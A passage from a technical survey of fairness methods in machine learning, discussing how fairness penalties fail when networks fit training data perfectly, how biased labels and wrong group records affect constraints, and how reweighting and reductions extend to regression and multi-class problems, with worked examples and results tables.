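As the first section showed, a classifier that predicts every label correctly has an equalized-odds gap of zero. When a network does this on the training data, a penalty on that gap has nothing left to reduce, even if the gap is large on new people. A Lagrange multiplier falls towards zero because the network appears to meet the limit. The same happens with penalties on differences in accuracy or loss between groups.

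If the groups have different rates of positive labels, a network that fits the labels perfectly reproduces that gap in its selection rates, so a penalty for violating demographic parity still counts against the perfect fit. The penalty doesn't guarantee parity on new data, because a flexible network may close the training gap by memorising different decisions for a few people, much as the kernel models in an earlier section got around the covariance limit.

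MinDiff, a maximum mean discrepancy penalty, is the main fairness method for training in TensorFlow's Responsible AI toolkit. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, with equal opportunity as the criterion. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in 162,770 CelebA photographs. Only 6% of the blond people in these photographs were men. Networks at least 11 channels wide could fit the training labels perfectly. The table gives the difference between men's and women's false-negative rates on test data, with penalty coefficients of 0 and 1.5.

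| Width | Perfect fit | Gap without MinDiff | Gap with MinDiff | Error without MinDiff | Error with MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 points | 37.1 points | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 9 | no | 44.8 points | 42.4 points | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 13 | yes | 42.8 points | 43.1 points | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 points | 41.6 points | 5.0% | 5.4% |

In the large networks, the training loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 steps, which left no gap for MinDiff to reduce. On Waterbirds, the penalty substantially reduced the gap in small models and had no effect in large ones. The contrast is less clear on CelebA, where MinDiff gained only 2 points at width 9 and the narrowest network in the table still had a gap of 37 points, so a coefficient of 1.5 may have been too low.

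Preventing a perfect fit restored much of the benefit. Veldanda and colleagues tried early stopping, L2 regularisation and "flooding", which replaces the ordinary loss L with |L − b| + b. When L falls below the chosen level b, training pushes it back up, which keeps it from reaching zero. To compare methods on equal terms, they then chose a threshold for each group that kept the gap within 10 points, and measured the error.

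At width 64, this error was 5.8% without MinDiff and 6.1% with it. Adding early stopping or flooding to MinDiff lowered it to 4.7%, although some of the improvement may come from the regularisation itself. Early stopping gave 4.7% when training stopped as the ordinary validation loss began to rise, but 6.8% when that loss included the penalty. On Waterbirds, early stopping and L2 regularisation worked better than flooding, which helped little.

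### Chest X-rays and faces

*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) tested several penalties on a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with a given condition above a random image without it. The table gives the difference between men's and women's AUC, averaged over the five conditions.

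| Training | Gap on validation images | Gap on test images |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.7 points | 8.7 points |
| Selection-rate penalty | 1.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Equal-loss penalty on validation images | 1.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Equalized-odds penalty on validation images | 0.9 points | 9.1 points |
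| Selection-rate penalty on validation images | 0.8 points | 5.4 points |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that penalties can make a network less fair on new data. Their evidence for harm is weak because the test set has only 234 images. On the validation set of about 44,700 images, no penalty changed the AUC gap by more than half a point, so the results better support the conclusion that the penalties had little effect. The results also don't directly test demographic parity, because the selection-rate penalty isn't designed to equalise AUC.

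The equal-loss penalty reduced the test gap, most for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), where the difference between men and women fell from 8.8 to 1.6 points. But the differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the network's flexible decision boundary, which can move to help one group at the expense of another that the penalty doesn't cover. The size of this effect is also uncertain because there were so few test images.

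Their face-recognition results are more convincing. They trained on over 185,000 photographs of 9,177 people and tested on 9,177 photographs of 1,000 others. An equal-loss penalty made the network fairer on the training data but hardly changed the accuracy gap between men and women in the test photographs.

In another experiment, they required the network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider angle than men's. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On new people, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points because women's accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 85.7%. A validation set with the same people as the training set would have made this method appear to work.

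A much cruder method, randomly swapping the identity labels on 30% of the men's photographs, worked better. It reduced the gap on new people from 4.6 to 3 points and raised women's accuracy by 0.8 points. The equivalent method on X-rays gave erratic results and lower accuracy.

### Where held-out data helps

If the training data no longer show a gap, it can be measured on data that the network hasn't fitted. Cherepanova and colleagues applied the penalty to held-out images (the last three rows of the table), and the gap on test images was larger than without a penalty. They suggest that the network overfitted the held-out images too, which is plausible because the penalty's gradient could change every parameter in the network.

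*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses held-out data more sparingly. Its version of the proxy-Lagrangian updates the model on the training set and uses the held-out set only to adjust the multipliers. With two constraints, only a few numbers depend directly on the held-out data, so it is much harder to overfit. The paper's bound on constraint violations depends on the size of the held-out set, not the complexity of the model. In the experiments, constraints held better on new data, even when the theory didn't apply.

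This may not be enough for a network that fits its training data perfectly. The multipliers only change how strongly training penalises a surrogate gap on the training set. If that gap is already near zero, as with MinDiff, a larger multiplier has little effect. The bound also assumes that every model in the class has losses on the training set close to its losses in the whole population, which is false for networks that can fit almost any labels.

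### Retraining the last layer

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze every layer but the last and train a new last layer with a fairness penalty on a balanced dataset. For CelebA, the balanced set had 1,569 photographs from each combination of sex and hair colour, including some that the original network hadn't trained on. The table shows averages over 20 runs, and the gap is the larger of the two equalized-odds differences.

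| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, penalty | 100% | 91.4% | 0 points | 49.9 points |
| Last layer, no penalty | 91.8% | 91.3% | 30.8 points | 32.7 points |
| Last layer, balanced data | 91.3% | 90.8% | 10.0 points | 20.7 points |
| Last layer, penalty | 89.8% | 90.1% | 17.7 points | 15.3 points |
| Last layer, both | 89.8% | 89.2% | 3.1 points | 10.7 points |

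The last layer alone has too few parameters to fit every label, so a gap reappears on the training data and the penalty can reduce it. Retraining the last layer on the unbalanced validation set without a penalty already cut the test gap by 17 points, so part of the improvement does not come from fairness methods. On UTKFace, another set of face photographs, the full method reduced the gap from 14.1 to 2.6 points, while accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.1%.

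The method depends on the frozen layers containing the right information. To check this, Mao and colleagues cut out the hair from CelebA photographs and retrained the last layer on 428 of these images. The retrained network predicted hair colour correctly for 86% of the worst group, compared with 27% for the original network on full photographs. The tasks aren't identical, but the result suggests that the original network had learned to recognise hair colour and gave it too little weight.

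### Margins for each group

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FIFA*, change the loss so that training places the boundary farther from small groups. Their reasoning is that a group's error on new data tends to be larger when it has few training examples and when those examples lie close to the boundary, so a wider margin can make up for a small sample. For a person in group a with label y, they subtract

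Δ = C / ñ^(1/4) + δ

from the score for the correct label. Here ñ is an adjusted count of the people with label y, which takes account of the sizes of the groups within it. C and δ are settings to tune, and δ is zero for the larger group.

They combined this with the reduction's grid search and trained on CelebA for equalized odds. With a limit of 1 point, the violation on test data fell from 20.3% to 2.8%. It fell less on tabular data with logistic regression, where overfitting is less of a problem, from 6.7% to 2.8% on the census income data and from 4.43% to 4.35% on the Dutch census.

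The CelebA result calls for caution because Deng and colleagues picked the settings that did best on the test data, which favours FIFA because it has more settings to tune. It is also unclear why the method works so well. By the formula in the two-applicant example, subtracting Δ from a margin is equivalent to multiplying the weight by e^Δ, so the effect should fade during long training. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* multiplies scores instead for this reason. C and δ were also at most 0.01, so Δ would correspond to a weight of no more than 1.02 on ordinary scores.

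### Large pretrained models

These experiments used networks that are small by current standards. The arguments about margins and perfect fits don't depend on size, but developers often fine-tune a pretrained model only briefly. BERT is typically fine-tuned for three or four passes through the data, and Byrd and Lipton found that its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme. Weights can therefore still affect a model after a short fine-tuning run, even if their effect would disappear with longer training.

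Pretraining can also help directly. In the theory of Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point but not on the examples' weights, so a better starting point can improve results. Mao and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and trained only a new last layer on CelebA. Balanced data and a penalty reduced the equalized-odds gap from 41.2 to 6.2 points, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.1%.

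Tuning such a model only for average accuracy may not make it fairer. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a misleading feature can improve predictions when new data resemble the training data. A developer therefore needs to measure the gap between groups on people whose data weren't used for training or tuning, and to include enough people from the smallest group for a reliable estimate.

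## Training data with biased labels or wrong group records

Measuring the gap between groups on new people helps only if their labels and group records are correct, and often they aren't. Many labels record past human decisions, which may be biased, and an organisation that never asked people their sex or race may have guessed it from their names.

A gap in the labels can also have different causes. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose records come from companies that favoured white men for board jobs, and a hospital survey in which some interviewers diagnose anxiety more readily than others. In both cases the labels are partly wrong, so some of the measured loss of accuracy from equal treatment may not be real. They also describe a bank that uses ethnicity as a stand-in for family support, which affects repayment but which the bank can't observe. There the labels are right,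 and equal treatment does make the bank's predictions somewhat less accurate.

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job. 80% of applicants with strong CVs are qualified, as are 20% of the rest. An assessor labels the men correctly but records a random half of the qualified women as unqualified.

| Applicants | Number | Qualified | Recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, strong CV | 200 | 160 | 160 |
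| Men, weak CV | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Women, strong CV | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Women, weak CV | 100 | 20 | 10 |

The best rule accepts everyone with a strong CV. It is wrong about 120 people (20%), but appears wrong about 150 (25%) when judged by the recorded labels. A rule that accepts only the men with strong CVs is wrong about 180 people (30%), but appears wrong about only 130 (22%). Ordinary training therefore produces the second rule, which rejects every woman, and that rule would also appear more accurate in a test on new data from the same assessor.

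### Blum and Stangl's model

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask when training on biased data with a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier for the true labels. In their model, a disadvantaged group B makes up a share r of the population. The best classifier accepts the same share of each group and errs at random on a share η of each. Qualified members of B enter the training data with probability β₊ and unqualified members with probability β₋. The assessor then mislabels each qualified member of B with probability ν. The example uses r = 1/3, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.5, with nobody missing from the training data (β₊ = β₋ = 1).

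They prove that training with an equal-opportunity constraint recovers the best classifier if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · [(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r · [(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition means that the best classifier makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone would, and the second means that it makes fewer than accepting everyone would. If group B is at most a third of the population, both conditions hold for any η below 25%, no matter how many qualified members are missing or mislabelled, as long as not all of them are.

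This works in the example because the best rule satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased labels. Of the applicants recorded as qualified, it accepts 160 of the 200 men and 40 of the 50 women, which is 80% of each. The rates match because the assessor's errors are random, so the 50 women are a representative sample of all the qualified women. The men-only rule has true-positive rates of 80% for men and zero for women, so the constraint excludes it. Rejecting everyone would also satisfy the constraint, but it would make 250 errors on the recorded labels.

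Other methods recover the best classifier in fewer situations. The entries for the three constraints assume that conditions like those above hold.

| Method | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both, with unqualified people missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | yes | yes | yes |
| Equalized odds | yes | no | no |
| Demographic parity | no | yes, in the example | no |
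| Reweighting | yes | yes | not always |

The best rule violates equalized odds on the mislabelled data because, among people recorded as unqualified, it accepts 40% of the women and only 20% of the men.

Demographic parity causes errors when qualified people are missing from the data. Suppose the assessor labels everyone correctly, but half of the qualified women never enter the data. That leaves 150 women, 60 of them with strong CVs. The most accurate rule now accepts 40% of the women and 50% of the men, which violates parity. The way to comply that adds the fewest errors is to accept another 15 women with weak CVs, most of them unqualified. Ordinary training would have done better, because it would still accept the women with strong CVs, most of whom are qualified even in the incomplete data.

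Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate for mislabelled data as well, which seems too strong. Mislabelling changes the labels but not the CVs, so the best rule still accepts half of each group. Of all rules with equal selection rates, it also makes the fewest errors against the recorded labels.

Their reweighting gives extra weight to the recorded positives in group B until the weighted odds of a positive label match group A's. In the mislabelled data those odds are 200:200 for men and 50:150 for women, so the weight is 3. Women with strong CVs then count as 120 positives and 60 negatives, and women with weak CVs as 30 positives and 90 negatives, so training gives the best rule. Any weight between 1.5 and 9 would give the same rule. Kamiran and Calders's reweighing also works here. But it moves both groups towards the overall rate of positive labels instead of raising the women's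 rate to the men's, and if the assessor had mislabelled 90% of the qualified women, the resulting classifier would reject all women.

Reweighting can fail when two kinds of bias cancel out in the share of positive labels. For example, 60 of 240 women might be qualified, with features that identify them exactly. If two-thirds of the unqualified women are missing from the data, leaving 60, and the assessor mislabels half of the qualified ones, the data contain 30 positives among 120 women, or 25%. If 25% of the men are also labelled positive, reweighting gives every example a weight of 1. But half of the qualified women are labelled negative, so with slightly more mislabelling the learner would reject all of them.

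### How far the recovery extends

Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, start from a simple observation. If a member of group B has a chance s of being qualified, the chance of a positive label in the biased data is

(1 − ν)s / [s + (β₋/β₊)(1 − s)]

This rises with s, so the bias changes recorded chances without changing anyone's rank within the group. A separate threshold for group B can therefore undo the bias, and the constraint helps training find that threshold.

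The result extends to three other settings. First, the noise η may vary from person to person, provided that it stays below some limit under ½ and the two groups have equal shares of qualified people. Second, the data may have any distribution if the classifier can decline to decide uncertain cases, but recovery then covers only the cases it decides. Third, any model class works if its best classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the true data and would remain the best after small distortions of the label probabilities, and if β₊ and β₋ are nearly equal.

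Sharma and Deshpande also state conditions for demographic parity. Their conditions for mislabelling agree with the example above, but those for missing people can't be right as stated. They imply recovery when half of the qualified members of B are missing and there is no noise, and Blum and Stangl use that case to show that the best classifier violates parity on the training data.

The theorems assume that the women recorded as qualified represent all qualified women. If the assessor mostly doubted women with career breaks, that would no longer be true, and the best classifier might fail the constraint. Biased data alone can't reveal this problem. The theorems also assume unlimited data. If only five qualified women remain in the sample, a true-positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

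### Jiang and Nachum's iterative weights

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume a different kind of assessor, one who tries to be accurate but has a bias against a group. Formally, the recorded label probabilities are as close as possible to the true ones, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, among all those with a given amount of unfairness. For demographic parity this has a simple consequence:

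recorded odds of a positive label = true odds × a constant for the group

With a constant of 1/6, Jiang and Nachum's bias turns an 80% chance of being qualified into a 40% chance of a positive label, as in the example. This bias affects only doubtful cases. People with a 100% chance of being qualified still always get a positive label, whereas Blum and Stangl's assessor would mislabel half of them too.

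Weights can reverse a constant factor in the odds. Since the analyst doesn't know the constant, the method searches for it, starting with λ = 0 for each group:

1. Train a classifier with the current weights.
2. Measure Δ, the group's selection rate minus the overall rate.
3. Replace λ with λ − (step size) · Δ.
4. Give the group's positive examples a weight of e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and its negative examples 1 / (1 + e^λ), then train again.

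If women's selection rate is 20 points below the overall rate and the step size is 1, λ becomes 0.2 and the weights become 0.55 and 0.45. For equal opportunity, Δ compares true-positive rates instead. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right λ, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels with a somewhat different mix of people. They also see a legal advantage in leaving the labels unchanged, because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

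Plain reweighing makes a weaker assumption, that labels in fair data would be independent of group, and computes its weights once, from the labels. Jiang and Nachum's weights respond to the classifier's predictions, so they keep growing while a gap remains. But their search for weights works only if the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. If two groups really repay loans at different rates, imposing demographic parity corrects for a bias that the labels don't have. Neither method can move a classifier away from a rule that fits every training label.

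Jiang and Nachum compared the method with ordinary training, group-specific thresholds and a Lagrangian method with hinge surrogates. Across five datasets and four fairness criteria, the method had the smallest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. For demographic parity on the census income data, it cut the violation from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error from 14.2% to 16.5%. Thresholds gave a violation of 0.013 and an error of 16.6%, while the Lagrangian method gave a violation of 0.020 and an error of 20.5%. For equal opportunity on COMPAS, thresholds gave a smaller violation and a lower error than the method did.

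These errors are all measured against the recorded labels, so we can't use them to check whether the method recovered the true ones. Jiang and Nachum tested this on handwritten digits, where the true labels are known. They changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2" and required each method to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true share.

| Training | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.9% |
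| Biased labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Thresholds | 89.8% |
| Lagrangian method | 94.1% |
| Iterative weights | 96.2% |

This corruption doesn't fit the assumed form, since a clear 7 can be labelled "2". However, an analyst with biased data rarely knows the true share of positives.

### Experiments with injected bias

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, removed or mislabelled members of the disadvantaged group in the training data but left the test data unchanged. They tested 110 levels and combinations of bias on four real datasets and one artificial one. The results of reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's method and the exponentiated-gradient reduction changed least as the bias grew. Grid search was very unstable, and the prejudice remover's results on COMPAS were so erratic that some fell outside the plots. Ordinary logistic regression stayed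 fairly stable and was often fairer than the methods designed for fairness.

The stability of reweighing has only weak theoretical support. Sharma and colleagues prove that, with enough data, reweighing's loss on unbiased data is at most about 16/α³ times the lowest possible, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. On the census income data α is about 0.08, so the bound allows a loss about 30,000 times the lowest possible.

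Recent experiments suggest that the type of bias matters as much as its amount. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels harmed fairness considerably more than under-representation, mainly by lowering the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate. In simulations for *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), no method did best under every bias. One method, based on counterfactual utility, ranked well when the labels were biased but worst when a feature was a distorted measurement. Penalties may work poorly when labels are biased. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that mark out regions of face photographs, and found that a fairness penalty and adversarial training brought little or no improvement.

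### Wrong group records

Errors in the group record affect a covariance, a rate constraint and a weight differently. Suppose a share q of each group's records is wrong, and that the errors have nothing to do with people's features or labels. Then

recorded covariance = (1 − 2q) · true covariance

When 20% of group records are wrong, the measured covariance shrinks to 60% of its true value. Limiting the measured covariance to zero still forces the true covariance to zero, but any positive limit allows a true covariance about 1.7 times as large as the limit.

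Wrong group records also shrink the measured gap in selection rates, especially when one group is small. If 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority and 20% of each group's records are wrong, the data list 260 people as minority members, but only 80 of them are. A real gap of 10 points is then measured as 2.8 points, and a constraint that limits the measured gap to 2 points allows a real gap of about 7.

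Reweighing has no zero limit to protect it from wrong group records. Suppose 500 men and 500 women have acceptance rates of 80% and 40%, as in the ten-applicant example. With correct records, reweighing gives accepted women a weight of 1.5 and removes the whole gap from the weighted labels. With 20% of group records wrong, accepted women get a weight of 1.25 if they are recorded as women and 0.83 if they are recorded as men. The gap between the real groups in the weighted labels then falls only from 40 points to 28.

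*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) measured the effect on the census income data by reversing the recorded sex of 20% of the training examples and keeping the test data clean. The experiment was repeated 100 times, and all the methods used linear support vector machines. In the table below, the ratio is the lower true-positive rate divided by the higher, and the last two columns show how often a statistical test found a difference between men and women.

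| Method | Ratio, correct records | Ratio, 20% wrong | Difference found, correct records | Difference found, 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.833 | 0.833 | 76% | 76% |
| Covariance constraint | 0.948 | 0.947 | 6% | 8% |
| Reduction | 0.939 | 0.903 | 12% | 33% |
| Dentcheva and Tian's method | 0.953 | 0.946 | 8% | 13% |

The covariance constraint hardly changed, as the formula predicts for a tight limit, while the reduction lost about a third of its benefit. Dentcheva and Tian's own method, which penalises differences between the groups' risks of error, was about as robust as the covariance constraint.

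Missing group labels do less damage than wrong ones. *FairSplit* (2026) tested this with a method for image classifiers on CelebA. Ordinary training had a demographic-parity gap of 52.8 points. The method reduced the gap to 28.0 points when 30% of the group labels were missing, but the gap was 53.1 points when 30% were wrong. Analysts who doubt some of their group labels may therefore do better to leave them blank than to guess.

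*Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic copies of datasets, with random noise added to protect individuals' privacy. Fairness methods that changed the data or the training were more fragile than those that adjusted the finished model's output.

### What robust methods guarantee

If the analyst knows the error rate and the errors are random, they can compensate by tightening the limit. In the minority example, limiting the recorded gap to 0.56 points keeps the real gap within 2 points. However, a gap that small is hard to measure without a lot of data.

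Distributionally robust optimisation can give a guarantee even when the error rate in the group records is unknown. It requires the fairness constraint to hold for every version of the groups within a chosen distance of the recorded ones, so the constraint also holds for the true groups if they lie within that distance. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) proves such a result for equal ranking quality across groups.

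Guaranteeing fairness despite wrong group records can severely reduce accuracy. Suppose a method must allow for the possibility that any 10% of the people recorded in each group belong to another group. Unless a classifier gives everyone the same decision, some pattern of these errors will shift a group's selection rate by 10 points or slightly less. If the gap between groups' selection rates is limited to 2 points, only accepting everyone or rejecting everyone is sure to meet the limit. A useful classifier needs a looser limit, better records or some knowledge of how the errors arise.

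*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 classifiers on four datasets while varying the noise in recorded sex. Only one of the three noise-tolerant methods did consistently well. So did two of the seven ordinary fair classifiers and one of the two methods that never use group membership and instead give more weight to examples with high errors. The best method varied between datasets.

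None of the three families of methods can correct for a group that is entirely missing from the training data. The reweighing formula divides by zero, the covariance is zero for every classifier, and the group's rate in a constraint is undefined. Equal opportunity also fails if the data contain women but none with a positive label, because the true positive rate for women is then undefined.

### When the population changes

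A guarantee for new data assumes that the new people come from the same population as the training data. When they don't, the kind of change determines which guarantees lapse:

- If only the sizes of the groups change, each group keeps its selection and error rates, so every gap stays the same. The reduction's limit on a group's distance from the overall rate may still fail, because the overall rate moves.
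- If the share of qualified people changes within a group, but qualified and unqualified people look the same as before, equalized odds survives and demographic parity lapses. Take a classifier with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in two groups that are each half qualified. It selects 50% of both. If the qualified share of one group falls to 30%, it selects 38% of that group.
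- If the features stay the same but their relation to the label changes, demographic parity survives and equal opportunity can lapse.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines fairness as stability under changes in the make-up of the groups. This definition gives guarantees for a range of populations, without needing to know which one the classifier will be used on.

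A classifier trained in one US state can go badly wrong in another. Dentcheva and Tian trained classifiers on data from 20,000 people in California to predict who has public health insurance, and tested them in eight states. The table gives the lowest true-positive rate among five racial groups divided by the highest, averaged over 100 runs.

| Test state | Ordinary training | Covariance constraint | Reduction | Dentcheva and Tian's method |
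|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.776 | 0.831 |
| Arizona | 0.729 | 0.748 | 0.751 | 0.808 |
| Georgia | 0.765 | 0.771 | 0.746 | 0.845 |
| Massachusetts | 0.758 | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.811 |
| All eight states | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.737 | 0.819 |

The reduction made the classifier fairer in California but less fair in Massachusetts. In California, tests found unequal true-positive rates in 6 of its 100 runs, compared with 21 for ordinary training. In Massachusetts, they found them in 35 runs, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Dentcheva and Tian's method did better on this ratio in every state, but it predicted less well than ordinary training in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage rates differ most from California's.

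## Regression, several classes and many groups

Nearly all the methods so far are designed for yes-or-no predictions and compare two groups, or at most a handful. But a lender may want to predict a number, such as the risk of default, and an employer may have to treat people fairly by sex, race and age at once. Some methods need only a small change to handle these cases, while others depend on a quantity that is no longer available.

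### Predicting a number

For a predicted number f(X), demographic parity means that the predictions have the same distribution in every group. At every threshold z,

P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) = P(f(X) ≥ z)

Statistical parity in regression requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, so that any cut-off applied later gives equal selection rates. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, extend the reduction to this condition. They scale labels and predictions to lie between 0 and 1 and replace each prediction with yes-or-no questions about whether it is at least 1/40, at least 2/40, and so on up to 1.

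With the squared loss (y − u)²/2, where u is the prediction, the cost of answering yes at threshold z is z − y. The example here is a male student with a grade average of 0.6, with only four thresholds for brevity.

| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of yes | −0.35 | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Cost of yes with a surcharge at 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

The best prediction rises for as long as each further yes lowers the total loss, which here means up to 0.5. If the model gives too many men a prediction of at least 0.5, the reduction adds a penalty for men at that threshold. With a penalty of 0.2, as in the last row, the student's best prediction drops to the step that starts at 0.25. All the answers come from one predicted number, so they can't contradict each other.

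Two groups and 40 thresholds give 160 inequalities, compared with four for a classifier. The bound on the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of inequalities, so with the earlier settings (B = 10 and ν = 0.1) it rises from about 257,000 to 813,000.

With enough data, the result is nearly as accurate as the best randomised predictor that meets the limits, and it nearly meets them at every threshold. Using 40 steps adds at most 1/40 to the loss. However, the parity guarantee applies only to predictions rounded down to the nearest step. If a model predicts 0.501 for every woman and 0.524 for every man, rounding makes them equal, but a cut-off of 0.51 applied to the original predictions selects all the men and no women. Deza and colleagues found that on real data the gap measured at the steps approximated the exact gap well.

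The exact version of the method needs 40 rows of training data per person. On 1,000 law students, a single call to the learner took 18.9 seconds. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu also give a shortcut that took 3.5 seconds. It gives each person a new target (0.25 for the student above) and fits an ordinary least-squares regression to the targets. The shortcut changes people's labels, as massaging does, and the theorems don't cover it.

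Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the census income data, the grades of 20,649 law students and violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. It greatly reduced the largest gap over all thresholds with little extra loss, except on the crime data, where reducing the gap increased the loss more. For grades and crime rates, it did better than a linear regression whose predictions had zero correlation with race. On the full income data, the older reduction for classifiers did slightly better, although it controls the gap at only one threshold. They attribute this to the limitations of their shortcuts.

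Deza and colleagues compared their convex method with this reduction, using linear regression. On the full law school data, their method took 56 seconds on average and the reduction took 1,417. The two had similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on the grades, and the convex method did better on the crime data. But the convex method couldn't reduce the gap below a certain level without an extra search, which took 628 seconds on average. They also found that the reduction's randomised predictors drew accurate but less fair models with high probability and fair but inaccurate ones with low probability, so a few students would get their prediction from an inaccurate model.

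### A cap on each group's loss

Bounded group loss is a different requirement, which caps the average loss in every group:

average loss in group a ≤ ζ

The loss function appears in both the objective and the constraint, so no thresholds are needed. Each round trains an ordinary learner in which every member of group a has weight 1 + λ_a / p_a, where λ_a is the group's multiplier and p_a is its share of the data. If a group makes up 10% of the data and its multiplier is 0.2, each member has a weight of 3.

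A constant prediction always satisfies statistical parity, but there may be no model that meets the cap for every group. The algorithm then returns a model that nearly meets the cap or reports that the problem has no solution. Agarwal and colleagues suggest taking failure as a sign that the group needs more data or more informative features. A model can't meet a cap by predicting worse for the better-served group, as it can with a limit on the *difference* between losses.

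The cap doesn't control who gets high predictions. A model that predicts every label perfectly meets any cap, and its predictions differ between groups as much as the labels do. Agarwal and colleagues ran experiments only on statistical parity, so their support for bounded group loss is theoretical. Yet bounded group loss is the version that Fairlearn and AIF360 provide for regression. Fairlearn describes its grid search as a variant of the bounded-group-loss algorithm, and AIF360 offers grid search under the same constraint.

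### Weights and penalties for continuous labels

Reweighing has no direct equivalent for regression. Its formula divides P(A = a) · P(Y = y) by P(A = a, Y = y), and it needs several people with the same label to work. If all n people have different labels, P(Y = y) and P(A = a, Y = y) are both 1/n, and the weight reduces to P(A = a). Every member of a 10% minority would then have a weight of 0.1 and everyone else 0.9, whatever their labels. These weights would reduce the minority's influence on training and leave any relation between group and label in place.

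An analyst could sort the labels into bins and compute a weight for each bin, or weight each label by its estimated frequency overall divided by its estimated frequency within the group. Wide bins leave differences inside them, and narrow ones contain few people. The ratio becomes very large where a label is common overall but rare in one group.

Methods that change only the features don't have this problem. Fairlearn's Correlation Remover, for example, doesn't use the label, so it works the same way for regression as for classification.

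Dependence penalties need the least adaptation. HSIC, MMD and HGR already compare scores instead of decisions, and in regression the score is the prediction. The mismatch between probabilities and decisions therefore disappears, unless someone later applies a cut-off and the penalty isn't exactly zero. As Deza and colleagues point out, penalties that compare only averages or other summary statistics are weaker, for the same reason as in classification.

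### Several classes

The reweighing formula works unchanged with any number of classes. Suppose a bank sorts 100 men and 100 women into three classes.

| Outcome | Men | Women | Weight for men | Weight for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Small loan | 30 | 40 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| Large loan | 50 | 20 | 0.7 | 1.75 |

In the weighted data, 30% of each group are refused, 35% get a small loan and 35% a large one. Merging the two loan sizes into "approved" would be simpler, but it would ignore that most approved men got a large loan and most approved women a small one. The limits of reweighing described earlier still apply, including that it has no effect on a model that fits every label.

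Reweighting needs one weight for each combination of class and group. The number of constraints grows faster, since demographic parity now has to limit the share of each group that receives each class, and equalized odds has to do this separately for each true label.

| Classes | Groups | Weights | Inequalities for demographic parity | Inequalities for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
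| 3 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 160 | 1,600 |

With two classes, a limit on one class also limits the other, which halves the number of constraints. A Lagrangian method can handle 1,600 multipliers, but estimating the rates is harder. With 10,000 people, eight groups and ten classes, each combination of group and true label contains 125 people on average.

With two classes, the reduction can express any pair of costs as one label and one weight, but this doesn't always work for three costs with three classes. For example, the cost might be 0 for refusing a person, 0.3 for giving them a small loan and 1 for giving them a large one, which no single label and weight can express. The analyst can instead enter the person three times, once with each label, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0. Each weight is the highest cost minus that label's cost, which preserves the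 differences between the three costs exactly.

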